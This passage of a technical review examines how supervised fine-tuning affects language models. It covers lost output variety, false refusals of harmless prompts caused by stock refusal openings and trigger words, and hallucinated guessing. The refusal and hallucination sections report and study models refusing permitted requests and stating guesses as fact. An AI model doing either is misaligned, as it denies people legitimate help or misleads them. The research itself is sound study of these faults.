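V is 1 if all K responses are identical and K if they are all unrelated. Suppose eight of sixteen stories are copies of one text and the other eight are copies of an unrelated text. Then the mean distance D is 0.53 and V is 2. Sixteen stories that all differ equally from one another can also have a D of 0.53, but their V is about 7.7. So a 60% fall in mean distance doesn't mean that 60% of the ideas have been lost.

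Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to a prompt are the same:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2$$

Its inverse, 1/C, is another effective number of choices. Suppose 50% of people answer a survey question "yes", 30% "no" and 20% "unsure". Two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, as they would if there were 2.6 equally common answers. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly has a collision probability of 0.66. The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the people's, which here is 1.74. An R above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and an R below 1 means they are more varied. R doesn't depend on which answers are common, so a model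 that said "unsure" 50% of the time, "yes" 30% and "no" 20% would have an R of 1 even though it gave all three answers at the wrong rates.

Long responses almost never match exactly, so instead of checking whether two are the same, Skobelev and colleagues score their similarity from 0 to 1 and average the scores over pairs.

### Three lines of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute released checkpoints from every stage of Olmo 3's training, so researchers can see when variety disappears. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of them, all with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and school mathematics to stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

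The checkpoints belong to three lines. The Think line had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by preference training with DPO and then RL. The Instruct line had the same three kinds of training on broader data. Its 2.2 million SFT examples contained no reasoning traces, and their responses came from several sources, including three generations of OpenAI models. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RL. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

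| Line | SFT | Preference training | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came at SFT. Instruct was still fairly varied after SFT, lost much more at preference training, and ended up about as varied as Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's responses came from two teachers with related training, which write similarly, and cross-entropy training reproduces that narrow mixture. The contrast was greatest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where Think was 66% less varied than the base model after SFT and Instruct only 8% less. In the paper's own figures, Instruct was less varied than Think after SFT on IFEval and WildBench, although the paper describes Think's greater loss as uniform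 across tasks.

This comparison has a serious confound, because the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, rather than from the base model. The −38 is therefore the combined result of two rounds of SFT, and the second restored a median 40% of the variety that the first had removed. This is good evidence that SFT can raise variety as well as lower it, but weaker evidence about what the Instruct data would have done to a base model. There are also only two lines, which differ in many ways, so nobody can say how much the number of teachers mattered.

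The 93% for RL-Zero also needs qualifying, because these models kept their variety partly by changing so little. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoid the problem of the starting point by including three models that had only been through pretraining. They fine-tuned these and other models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with model-written responses. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores the overlap of words and phrases between responses on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means less variety. On short open-ended prompts, SFT raised the score from 12.7 to 44.5 for Mistral-12B, from 13.9 to 45.0 for OLMo-2-13B and from 8.4 to 35.9 for Pythia-12B. Ordinary SFT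 on a modest set of model-written demonstrations seems to make a base model much more repetitive.

Some of the loss of variety might come from the prompt's format rather than the model's parameters. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) for the finding that chat templates reduce variety, so a comparison that gives the SFT model a template and the base model plain text changes both the parameters and the format.

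Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format, the reasoning that Think models write before an answer, by starting each response with an empty reasoning block. They conclude that this never restored variety. Their figures for the SFT checkpoint support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, but not on summarization, where the mean distance between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 0.083 to 0.249, close to the base model's 0.279. The summaries also got much worse. Their win rate against reference summaries fell from 97% to 56%, so the extra variety may have been mostly bad summaries.

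### Removed errors and real narrowing

Variety is most desirable in stories, and the base model's outputs varied more there than on any other task, with a Vendi score of 6.9 out of a possible 16. SFT cut this to 2.9 in the Think line and 3.2 in the Instruct line, and the final model in each line scored 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, still chose the Think SFT model's stories over the base model's in 96.8% of comparisons and the Instruct SFT model's in 93.1%. It chose the final models' stories in more than 97%. RL-Zero kept all of the base model's variety, and its stories beat the base model's in about half of comparisons.

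A judge comparing two stories can't tell that the SFT model's next fifteen will be very similar. The SFT model is probably better for a reader who wants one story, but perhaps not for a writer looking for ideas. Karouzos and colleagues treat these win rates as background because model judges are known to be unreliable on creative work.

Whether variety falls also depends on how it is measured. The stories converged in meaning, but their vocabulary became more varied, with a score for distinct phrases rising from 0.23 to 0.73 after SFT in the Think line. A classifier that estimates whether one text contradicts another found almost as much disagreement between the stories as before SFT. The stories were similar in the broad content that embeddings capture, but they weren't paraphrases of a single plot.

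On tasks with right answers, losing variety can be an improvement, because some of the lost variety may be errors. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the mean distance among all sixteen outputs and again among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, SFT in the Think line lowered the distance from 0.172 to 0.061 among all outputs, and from 0.135 to 0.060 among correct outputs. The drop among correct outputs is about two thirds of the drop among all outputs, so roughly a third of the lost variety consisted of errors.

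By the paper's calculation, real narrowing accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57–64% on mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP and less than 10% on another programming test, HumanEval. These shares depend on the method of averaging. For MBPP, the averages in the paper's appendix imply about 65% for the finished Think model. The base model also solves few programming problems, so there are few correct programs to compare.

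Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many times and take a majority vote. With sixteen votes, the base model's score on GSM8K rose from 56.0% to 80.4%, while the finished Think model gained only 0.4 points. Think had less room to improve, though, because it already scored 93% with a single answer, higher than the base model with sixteen votes.

It is fairer to compare models at equal accuracy. The finished Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model each solved about 49% of algebra problems on the first attempt. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to RL-Zero's score but only 7 to Think's.

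### When more data brings the model closer to people

Skobelev and colleagues compare the model with the people who supplied the data, and they ask whether fitting a model to a finite sample pushes its variety in any particular direction. Let p be the target distribution over the next token in some context, and q the distribution that a model learns. If one trained many models on fresh samples of data, the learned distributions would differ from run to run. Let b be their average minus the target, which is the bias. The average gap in collision probability is then

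$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\|b\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\,p \cdot b}_{\text{alignment}}$$

This follows from writing the average of q as p + b and expanding the square. The variance and squared bias can't be negative, so they can only increase repetition. Suppose people say "yes" and "no" equally often, half the trained models output "yes" 70% of the time, and the other half output it 30% of the time. The models are right on average, but random training error alone makes each one more repetitive than people, with a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5.

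The alignment term can outweigh the other two. Suppose people say "yes" 90% of the time and a barely trained model still says it 50% of the time. The bias is −0.4 for "yes" and +0.4 for "no", so the squared bias is 0.32 and the alignment term is −0.64. The model's collision probability is 0.32 lower than the people's, so its answers are too varied. Whether a model with little training repeats itself too much therefore depends on where it started and on the data.

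Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap must close as the model approaches its target. For any similarity score between 0 and 1,

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The collision probability is an average over pairs of independent responses. If the similarity score is at most 1, two such averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. That divergence is twice the divergence between the distributions of single responses, so the averages differ by at most the square root of the single-response divergence.

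The quantity on the right is the divergence that cross-entropy training lowers. But the bound is useful only when the divergence over the whole response is below 1. At 0.01 per token, a response of 100 tokens already reaches 1, and the bound then allows any gap. It is therefore of little use for essays or stories.

The main experiment used short answers, where the theory does apply. Skobelev and colleagues took four small instruction-trained models from Google and Alibaba and fine-tuned them on answers to three large surveys, the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt gave a person's age, sex, education and other demographic details, followed by a survey question and its possible answers. They then compared the model's probabilities with the answers of at least 60 respondents from the same demographic group.

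Before this fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they offered roughly one to two thirds of the human variety. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started at about 1, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio on the General Social Survey to 2.2. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys, and with the full data the medians were between 0.99 and 1.02. The models also came much closer to the actual distribution of answers, so their variety wasn't just random. For respondents whose answers weren't used in training, the median ratios were slightly higher, at 1.01 to 1.08.

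A second experiment used programs people had submitted to programming contests. Skobelev and colleagues sampled 32 programs per problem at temperature 1 and counted the edits needed to turn one program's structure into another's. The collision ratios in the table cover only problems with usable outputs both before and after fine-tuning, while the shares of usable programs cover all 2,647 problems.

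| Starting model | Collision ratio before | Collision ratio after | Usable programs before | Usable programs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |

The ratios moved toward 1 from both above and below. The two Qwen models' excess variety is doubtful because the measure leaves out everything that isn't valid Python. It excluded 86.5% of the larger Qwen model's initial output, and that model's default settings also had it write out reasoning first, within a limit of 1,024 tokens. Gemma 3's fall from 1.64 is the most convincing result because nearly all of its programs were valid throughout.

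### Reconciling the two studies

Karouzos and colleagues find that SFT removed up to 62% of a model's variety, while Skobelev and colleagues find that SFT brings variety to the right level. The findings differ mainly because the first compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and the second compares it with its demonstrators. A model can be far less varied than its base model and still match its demonstrators if those demonstrators are two similar reasoning models whose wrong answers have been filtered out.

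The data also differ in how many responses each prompt has. Each survey question had dozens of answers from people in the same group, and most contest problems had many accepted solutions, so the models could learn how much people's answers vary. Ordinary SFT data usually contain one response per prompt, so the model has to learn the variety from similar prompts. With little data it may become too confident, as Qwen3.5-2B did at first. This could explain part of the repetition after training on Alpaca, but it's unlikely to be the main cause in the Think line, which had 2.3 million examples.

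Sampling temperature also affects variety, because low temperatures favor the most typical answer. Skobelev and colleagues used the model's full probabilities or a temperature of 1, while Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6. For the survey question with answers split 50–30–20, a perfect imitator sampled at 0.6 would have a collision ratio of 1.2. The base model also lost variety at 0.6, but only about 11%, so temperature can't explain most of the difference between it and the SFT models.

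On this reading, SFT pulls a model's variety toward that of its demonstrations, and Olmo 3 became less varied mostly because its demonstrations were narrow. Neither study measured the variety of the teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, by sampling them sixteen times on the same 15 tasks. The explanation would be right if the teachers were as repetitive as the Think model after SFT, but if they were much more varied, SFT would have removed variety that was in its data. Nor did either study test a model trained on many human-written essays or stories for each prompt.

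Unlike SFT, some related methods have a built-in preference for typical answers, even with unlimited data. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a model grades its own attempts while looking at a correct solution. Attempts that resemble the solution get higher grades than equally correct ones that don't, and common approaches are the most likely to appear as the solution. On a path-finding task and science questions, models trained this way did well on a first attempt but gained much less from further attempts than models trained with RL.

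### Randomness, poems and metaphors

Creativity needs more than variety, but a model with predictable outputs is unlikely to be original. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested the unpredictability of Llama 3.1 models in several ways. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model chose fairly evenly. All the fine-tuned versions strongly favored 7, though the version with only SFT was the least uneven of them. People also favor 7 when they try to be random, so a fine-tuned model may imitate a person's choices better than the base model does, even if its numbers are less random.

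West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that had access to their probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for models with 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
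|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and preference training | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, finished | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT made the model more predictable, and preference training made it even more so. In hide-and-seek, unpredictability fell by 45 points with SFT and by another 36 with preference training. The results don't show whether the SFT data caused the first drop or whether it came just from a tendency to give a single best answer.

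West and Potts had people compare four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model produced the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. Its winning coffee poem begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine, original", while one from the finished Tülu 3 begins "Rich aroma fills the air". People's overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and essentially not at all with originality (−0.08).

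The contest was small, with five poems per model on each topic. It shows a difference between base models and finished assistants, but it didn't include the model trained only with SFT, so it doesn't show which stage of training caused the difference.

Preference training is a plausible cause of lost variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that annotators tend to prefer the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when two responses are equally correct. Because of this typicality bias, even a reward model that predicted annotators' preferences perfectly would steer training toward conventional text. The bias comes from judging responses rather than imitating them, but it could also enter SFT because developers now often generate several candidate demonstrations and keep the one a judge prefers.

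If many assistants learn from similar data and similar judges, they might also come to resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models that each answered open-ended prompts 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight models, though they could all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. In the paper's best-known example, the models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses reportedly formed just two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

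Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used a model to label the responses, and a river appeared in 80.5% of them. A sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%) were both more common than a weaver (13.6%), and many other images, such as a glacier, were rarer. The river was therefore the only dominant metaphor, rather than one of two. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

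Their more important objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the similarity threshold that the original paper had used as a sign of convergence. The original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

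Neither paper includes a test in which people wrote metaphors about time. If most people would also choose a river, the models' choice would be typical. Even then, a popular assistant gives the same metaphor to a very large number of users, while a person writes one for a single occasion. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests the models can still produce rarer ideas.

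### Losses meant to preserve variety

Several researchers have tried to keep more of the base model's variety by changing the SFT loss. In GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximization, the training program compares the demonstrated token with a sharpened version of the model's prediction. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that this is equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy on the model's probabilities at a temperature β below 1, so the gradient for the score of token v becomes

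$$p^{\beta}_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y], \qquad p^{\beta}_v \propto p_v^{1/\beta}$$

where y is the demonstrated token. Suppose the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.8 and one alternative 0.2. Ordinary SFT has a gradient of −0.2 for the demonstrated token. With β = 0.5, the sharpened probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, and the gradient is only −0.06. GEM therefore stops pushing sooner and leaves more probability on the alternative.

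GEM pushes a model toward more variety than the demonstrators had. If the demonstrators choose between two answers in a ratio of 80 to 20, the GEM loss with β = 0.5 is lowest when the model chooses in a ratio of 67 to 33. Sampling that model at temperature 0.5 would restore the 80 to 20 ratio. Real training runs are too short to reach the lowest loss, as Klypa and Cherednichenko note, so a GEM model differs from an ordinary SFT model sampled at a higher temperature.

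Their own method, TOFU (tempered focal loss), adds a weight that depends on how well the model already predicts the demonstrated token. The weight comes from focal loss, a method from image recognition for learning rare categories. If p is the probability of the demonstrated token and γ is a setting, the weight is

$$g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

With γ = 2, a token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 has about 3% of its normal effect on training, while a token at 0.2 has about 116%, so training concentrates on the demonstrations' less common choices. The table shows results for OLMo-2-13B after training on Alpaca. Overlap is measured by Self-BLEU, with lower scores meaning more varied outputs, and a model judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

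| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short prompts | Quality, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

The model trained with TOFU wrote stories as varied as the base model's and kept most of the improvement in quality. The results for the other five models were similar. Another loss that rewards variety (last row) produced the most varied responses of all, but they were mostly poor. Klypa and Cherednichenko found no decline in factual knowledge with TOFU, and models that already refused harmful requests continued to do so.

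The drawback is clearer in mathematics, where models were scored on both their average success rate and pass@k, the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B averaged 60.1% after ordinary SFT and 46.8% after TOFU, but its pass@k rose from 81.7% to 88.0%. GEM had the opposite effect, raising the average slightly to 61.5% and lowering pass@k to 76.2%. On the other two mathematics tests, TOFU's average was usually within a few points of ordinary SFT's, and its pass@k was always higher.

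A loss like TOFU is therefore most useful when a program can check many attempts, or when a person wants a list of ideas to choose from. Ordinary SFT is usually better for someone who will see only one answer. The survey results suggest that developers with plenty of varied human data may not need a special loss, and GEM could even make their model more varied than the people it imitates. Klypa and Cherednichenko didn't test whether the added variety survives later RL or helps it, which is the purpose of some similar losses, such as SED-SFT.

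## Needless refusals and invented facts

A demonstration contains a response but often not the grounds for it. A labeler might decline to explain how to shoot someone because a person could get hurt, and might name an author's birthplace after looking it up. The model trains only on the prompts and responses, so it can lower its loss by learning to refuse prompts that contain the word "shoot" and to name a plausible town whenever someone asks for a birthplace. The first habit leads to false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. The second leads to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. There is good evidence that SFT teaches habits of the first kind, and more mixed evidence that it teaches the second.

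### Stock refusals and dangerous-sounding words

Researchers test for false refusals with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" To find out which part of a refusal in the training data causes this problem, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") from the reasons that usually follow it. They had a larger model rewrite 256 refusals in several forms and mixed each set with the same 1,024 general examples from Alpaca. They then trained base models on the mixtures, so that earlier refusal training could not affect the results.

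The table shows the percentage of prompts that two of the models answered. The harmless prompts come from a test called XSTest, and the harmful ones from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Form of the refusals in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39 | 2 and 2 | 49 | 1 and 0 |
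| Reasons, with the stock statement at the end | 60 | 2 and 4 | 60 | 3 and 2 |
| Stock statement only | 48 | 3 and 2 | 56 | 5 and 1 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 2 and 6 | 75 | 4 and 6 |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 66 | 3 and 2 | 69 | 4 and 3 |
| Reasons only, naming the request | 80 | 4 and 5 | 83 | 6 and 8 |

Most refusals in the original dataset had the form in the first row, and the Llama model trained on it refused most of the harmless prompts. Removing the stock statement raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 71%. Reasons that named the act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") raised it to 80%, while reasons that mentioned only "this kind of behavior" did less well. A model can still refuse a harmful request without the stock statement. When asked how to blow up a house, the reasons-only model wrote that doing so is illegal and dangerous, suggested professional help,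 and gave no instructions.

Llama complied with between 2% and 6% of harmful prompts throughout. Mistral's compliance rose from at most 1% to 6% and 8%, so its improvement came with a loss of safety. On four tests of disguised harmful requests, though, both models were about as safe with reasons only as with the full refusals.

The loss may explain why the stock opening does so much harm. A fifth of the training examples were refusals, and in the first row they all began in nearly the same way. A model can predict that opening just by recognizing that a prompt sounds dangerous, usually from a word like "steal", but it has to work out what the user is asking for to predict a sentence about counterfeiting.

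Kim and Kim tested this idea by deleting words from harmless prompts and measuring how the model's first token changed. After training on full refusals, deleting isolated risky words or words with little meaning had the most effect in about 90% of the prompts they inspected. After training on reasons only, deleting meaningful phrases had the most effect in over 97%.

In another experiment, they added the stock statement only where the harmful prompt contained one chosen word, which affected about 51 of the 256 refusals. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, down from 88%. For "drug" the share fell from 80% to 70%, and for "steal" from 64% to 52%. The drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, was three prompts out of 50. "Money" had the largest drop, from 60% to 36%, but models that had the statement on one of the other words answered only 42% of the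 money prompts, so most of that drop was not specific to choosing "money".

Any fixed opening that appears only after harmful prompts, not just an apology, seems to give the model an easy pattern to learn. When Kim and Kim began every refusal with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reasons, Llama answered 44% of the harmless prompts, hardly more than with the apology. With fifteen different wordings of the refusal statement, it answered 55%.

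The pattern also appeared without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave the Llama base model five worked examples in its prompt, two of them about safety. It answered 81% of the harmless prompts when the safety examples contained only reasons, and 52% when they also contained the stock statement. So a base model may associate such statements with a cautious writer, and SFT on stock refusals would then strengthen an association from pretraining.

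### Why refusals spread

Suppose the model takes one training step on a prompt x with the refusal y, at learning rate η. To a first approximation, the step changes the log probability of the same refusal after another prompt x′ by

$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The product on the right is large when the two prompts depend on the same parameters in the same way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a closely related similarity for the first token of the response, using small sets of toxic, toxic-looking and ordinary prompts. The toxic and toxic-looking prompts were very similar by this measure, and SFT hardly changed that. Training the model to refuse "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" therefore also makes it more likely to refuse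 a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

Lu and colleagues trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. Refusal rates rose together for toxic prompts and prompts that only looked toxic. The two larger models ended up refusing more than 90% of the toxic prompts, but all three refused more than 20% of the prompts that only looked toxic. The smallest model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

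Their remedy is a short stage before SFT that separates the model's internal representations of toxic prompts from those of harmless prompts that look toxic. They report fewer false refusals and little loss of safety. They used five tests of false refusals. One of these, XSTest, also supplied the harmless prompts for the extra stage, so the other four are better evidence.

Harmful requests also contain plenty of harmless language. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help making a video testimonial in which actors pretend to be customers. Training the model to refuse this request also makes it more likely to refuse when someone says "Can you help me" or wants to create a video. Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers.

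To isolate needless refusals, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. They started from a Llama 3 chat model that someone had modified to refuse almost nothing. It refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts before SFT, all of them after SFT on refusals alone, and 71% when ordinary instructions carried 80% of the weight in the loss. The rate was lower for paraphrases that resembled the training prompts less, falling to 45% for the loosest.

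Xue and colleagues then paired the cleaned-up prompts with helpful answers and used them as the harmless part of the training data. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, using both SFT and a form of RL in which a program scores whether a response is harmful. The first four rows of the table show the percentage of harmless prompts that the modified Llama 3 refused, and the last row shows the percentage of harmful prompts that it answered.

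| Test | Before training | SFT, Alpaca | SFT, matched data | RL, Alpaca | RL, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general chat) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SQL-1k (database queries) | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| OR-Bench, hard set (harmless but dangerous-sounding) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful) | 84.6 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

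The matched data worked much better than the far larger general set. The reason is the same as when Lin and colleagues varied the value of a king in their card game. If harmless wording appears with both refusals and answers, it no longer predicts refusal, and the model has to rely on whether the intent is harmful.

The paper states that SFT on matched data brings refusals below their original level, but none of its SFT results show this. After this training, the model still refused 59% of the hardest harmless prompts, up from 17%.

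The model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems had probably learned to refuse almost anything that didn't look like the Alpaca data, which is a more basic fault than sensitivity to words like "kill". SFT on refusals doesn't always have this effect, since Kim and Kim's Llama model solved 57% of GSM8K after training on full refusals and Alpaca. Xue and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can misclassify answers.

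### How much caution comes from later training

The same table compares SFT with RL. With Alpaca as the harmless data, SFT made the model refuse all kinds of prompts, while RL made it refuse almost only those that sounded dangerous. RL may have protected the model's behavior on ordinary questions by training it on its own responses and penalizing drift from the original model. But the two methods did equally badly on the prompts that sounded most dangerous. The comparison covers only one model, and this kind of RL doesn't train on human preferences.

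The best-known case in preference training is InstructGPT's hedging. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their finished model sometimes gave a long, noncommittal answer to a simple question, stating that there was no single right answer when one was fairly clear. OpenAI had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and the researchers suspected that labelers had ranked hedged answers higher and that the reward model had learned this preference. If so, the hedging came from the labelers' rankings rather than their written demonstrations.

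SFT on its own outputs made Llama 2 more cautious, and a reward model helped limit this. Touvron and colleagues put a safety preprompt, an instruction to be a responsible assistant, before a user's prompt and collected the model's response. They then trained the model on the prompt and response without the preprompt, so it learned to give cautious answers without being instructed to. This increased false refusals on ordinary prompts and could make answers vague even on adversarial ones. The team therefore used the method only on adversarial prompts, and kept a new response only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. Kutasov and colleagues later also removed an instruction before training, but their instruction produced ethical reasoning that stayed in the response.

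Kim and Kim's results show that SFT on refusals is enough to make a base model far too cautious. Later training can add to the caution or reduce it. None of these experiments measures the same model's false refusals after SFT and again after preference training, so they don't show how much each stage contributes.

Finished models usually refuse much less than the ones in these experiments. For *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 harmless prompts containing alarming words and judged the responses by hand. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of them fully or partly, and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. Qwen2-VL, a model that also processes images, refused about 27%, according to the paper's breakdown by type of prompt. It also refused the largest share of harmful prompts, about 91% compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1. Longer role-play conversations were much harder for the models, even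 though every request was safe in its setting. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of the time in these conversations.

In 2026, some of the unnecessary blocking in leading products comes from classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests, and not from the model's training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It adds that Fable 5.1's classifiers will still block some harmless uses, especially in cybersecurity, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

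Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, and that an older model answers instead. This figure includes requests the safeguards are meant to catch, so it isn't a false-refusal rate. Rates also depend heavily on the subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that an older model answered about 8% of the tasks it gave Fable 5, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

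Models still show a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### Schulman's argument about guessing

In a 2023 talk on truthfulness in language models, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman divided hallucinations roughly into two types, according to The Decoder. Sometimes a model completes a pattern, for instance by failing to express uncertainty or by continuing an earlier mistake, and sometimes it guesses wrong. The talk is best known for the argument that SFT encourages guessing, which the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote out at length in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). Goldberg explains that the problem arises when a model has to answer questions from its own knowledge, rather than summarize a text or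 write a story.

If a demonstration correctly answers a factual question and the model already knows the answer, training teaches it to use what it knows. If the model doesn't know the answer, training still makes that answer more likely. The model may memorize only that fact, which does little harm. But if it generalizes, it learns to give an answer of the right type even when it doesn't know the correct one. Developers can't easily avoid such examples because they don't know exactly what the model knows.

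The loss gives the same result. Suppose labelers look up the birthplaces of a thousand obscure authors and always name a town. A model that knows none of these authors minimizes its loss by giving each town a probability in proportion to how often it is a birthplace. "I don't know" gets almost no probability because no labeler wrote it. So a model can imitate the labelers as well as its own knowledge allows and still state falsehoods as confidently as they state facts they looked up.

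Labelers could write "I don't know" more often, but this would reflect gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's. The same mismatch occurs when demonstrations come from another model, as most now do. Goldberg points out that the student model may make up answers when only its teacher had learned the facts, and decline to answer when only the student had learned them.

RL avoids this problem in principle, because it scores the model's own attempts. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

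$$p - (1 - p)\,c > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With c = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Cross-entropy on labelers' answers has no such threshold. Goldberg acknowledges that the RL solution has a practical difficulty, because a model that never says "I don't know" never receives the score for it. Some SFT on abstaining may therefore have to come first.

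In the comments on Goldberg's essay, one reader objected that InstructGPT's SFT model had hallucinated less than both GPT-3 and the models after RL. Another replied that the SFT model's advantage over the RL models appeared only at the largest size. But the InstructGPT evaluation covered tasks such as summarization, where a hallucination is a statement not found in the text the user supplied. Schulman's argument is about questions with no such text, so the InstructGPT result doesn't test it.

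### The first controlled test

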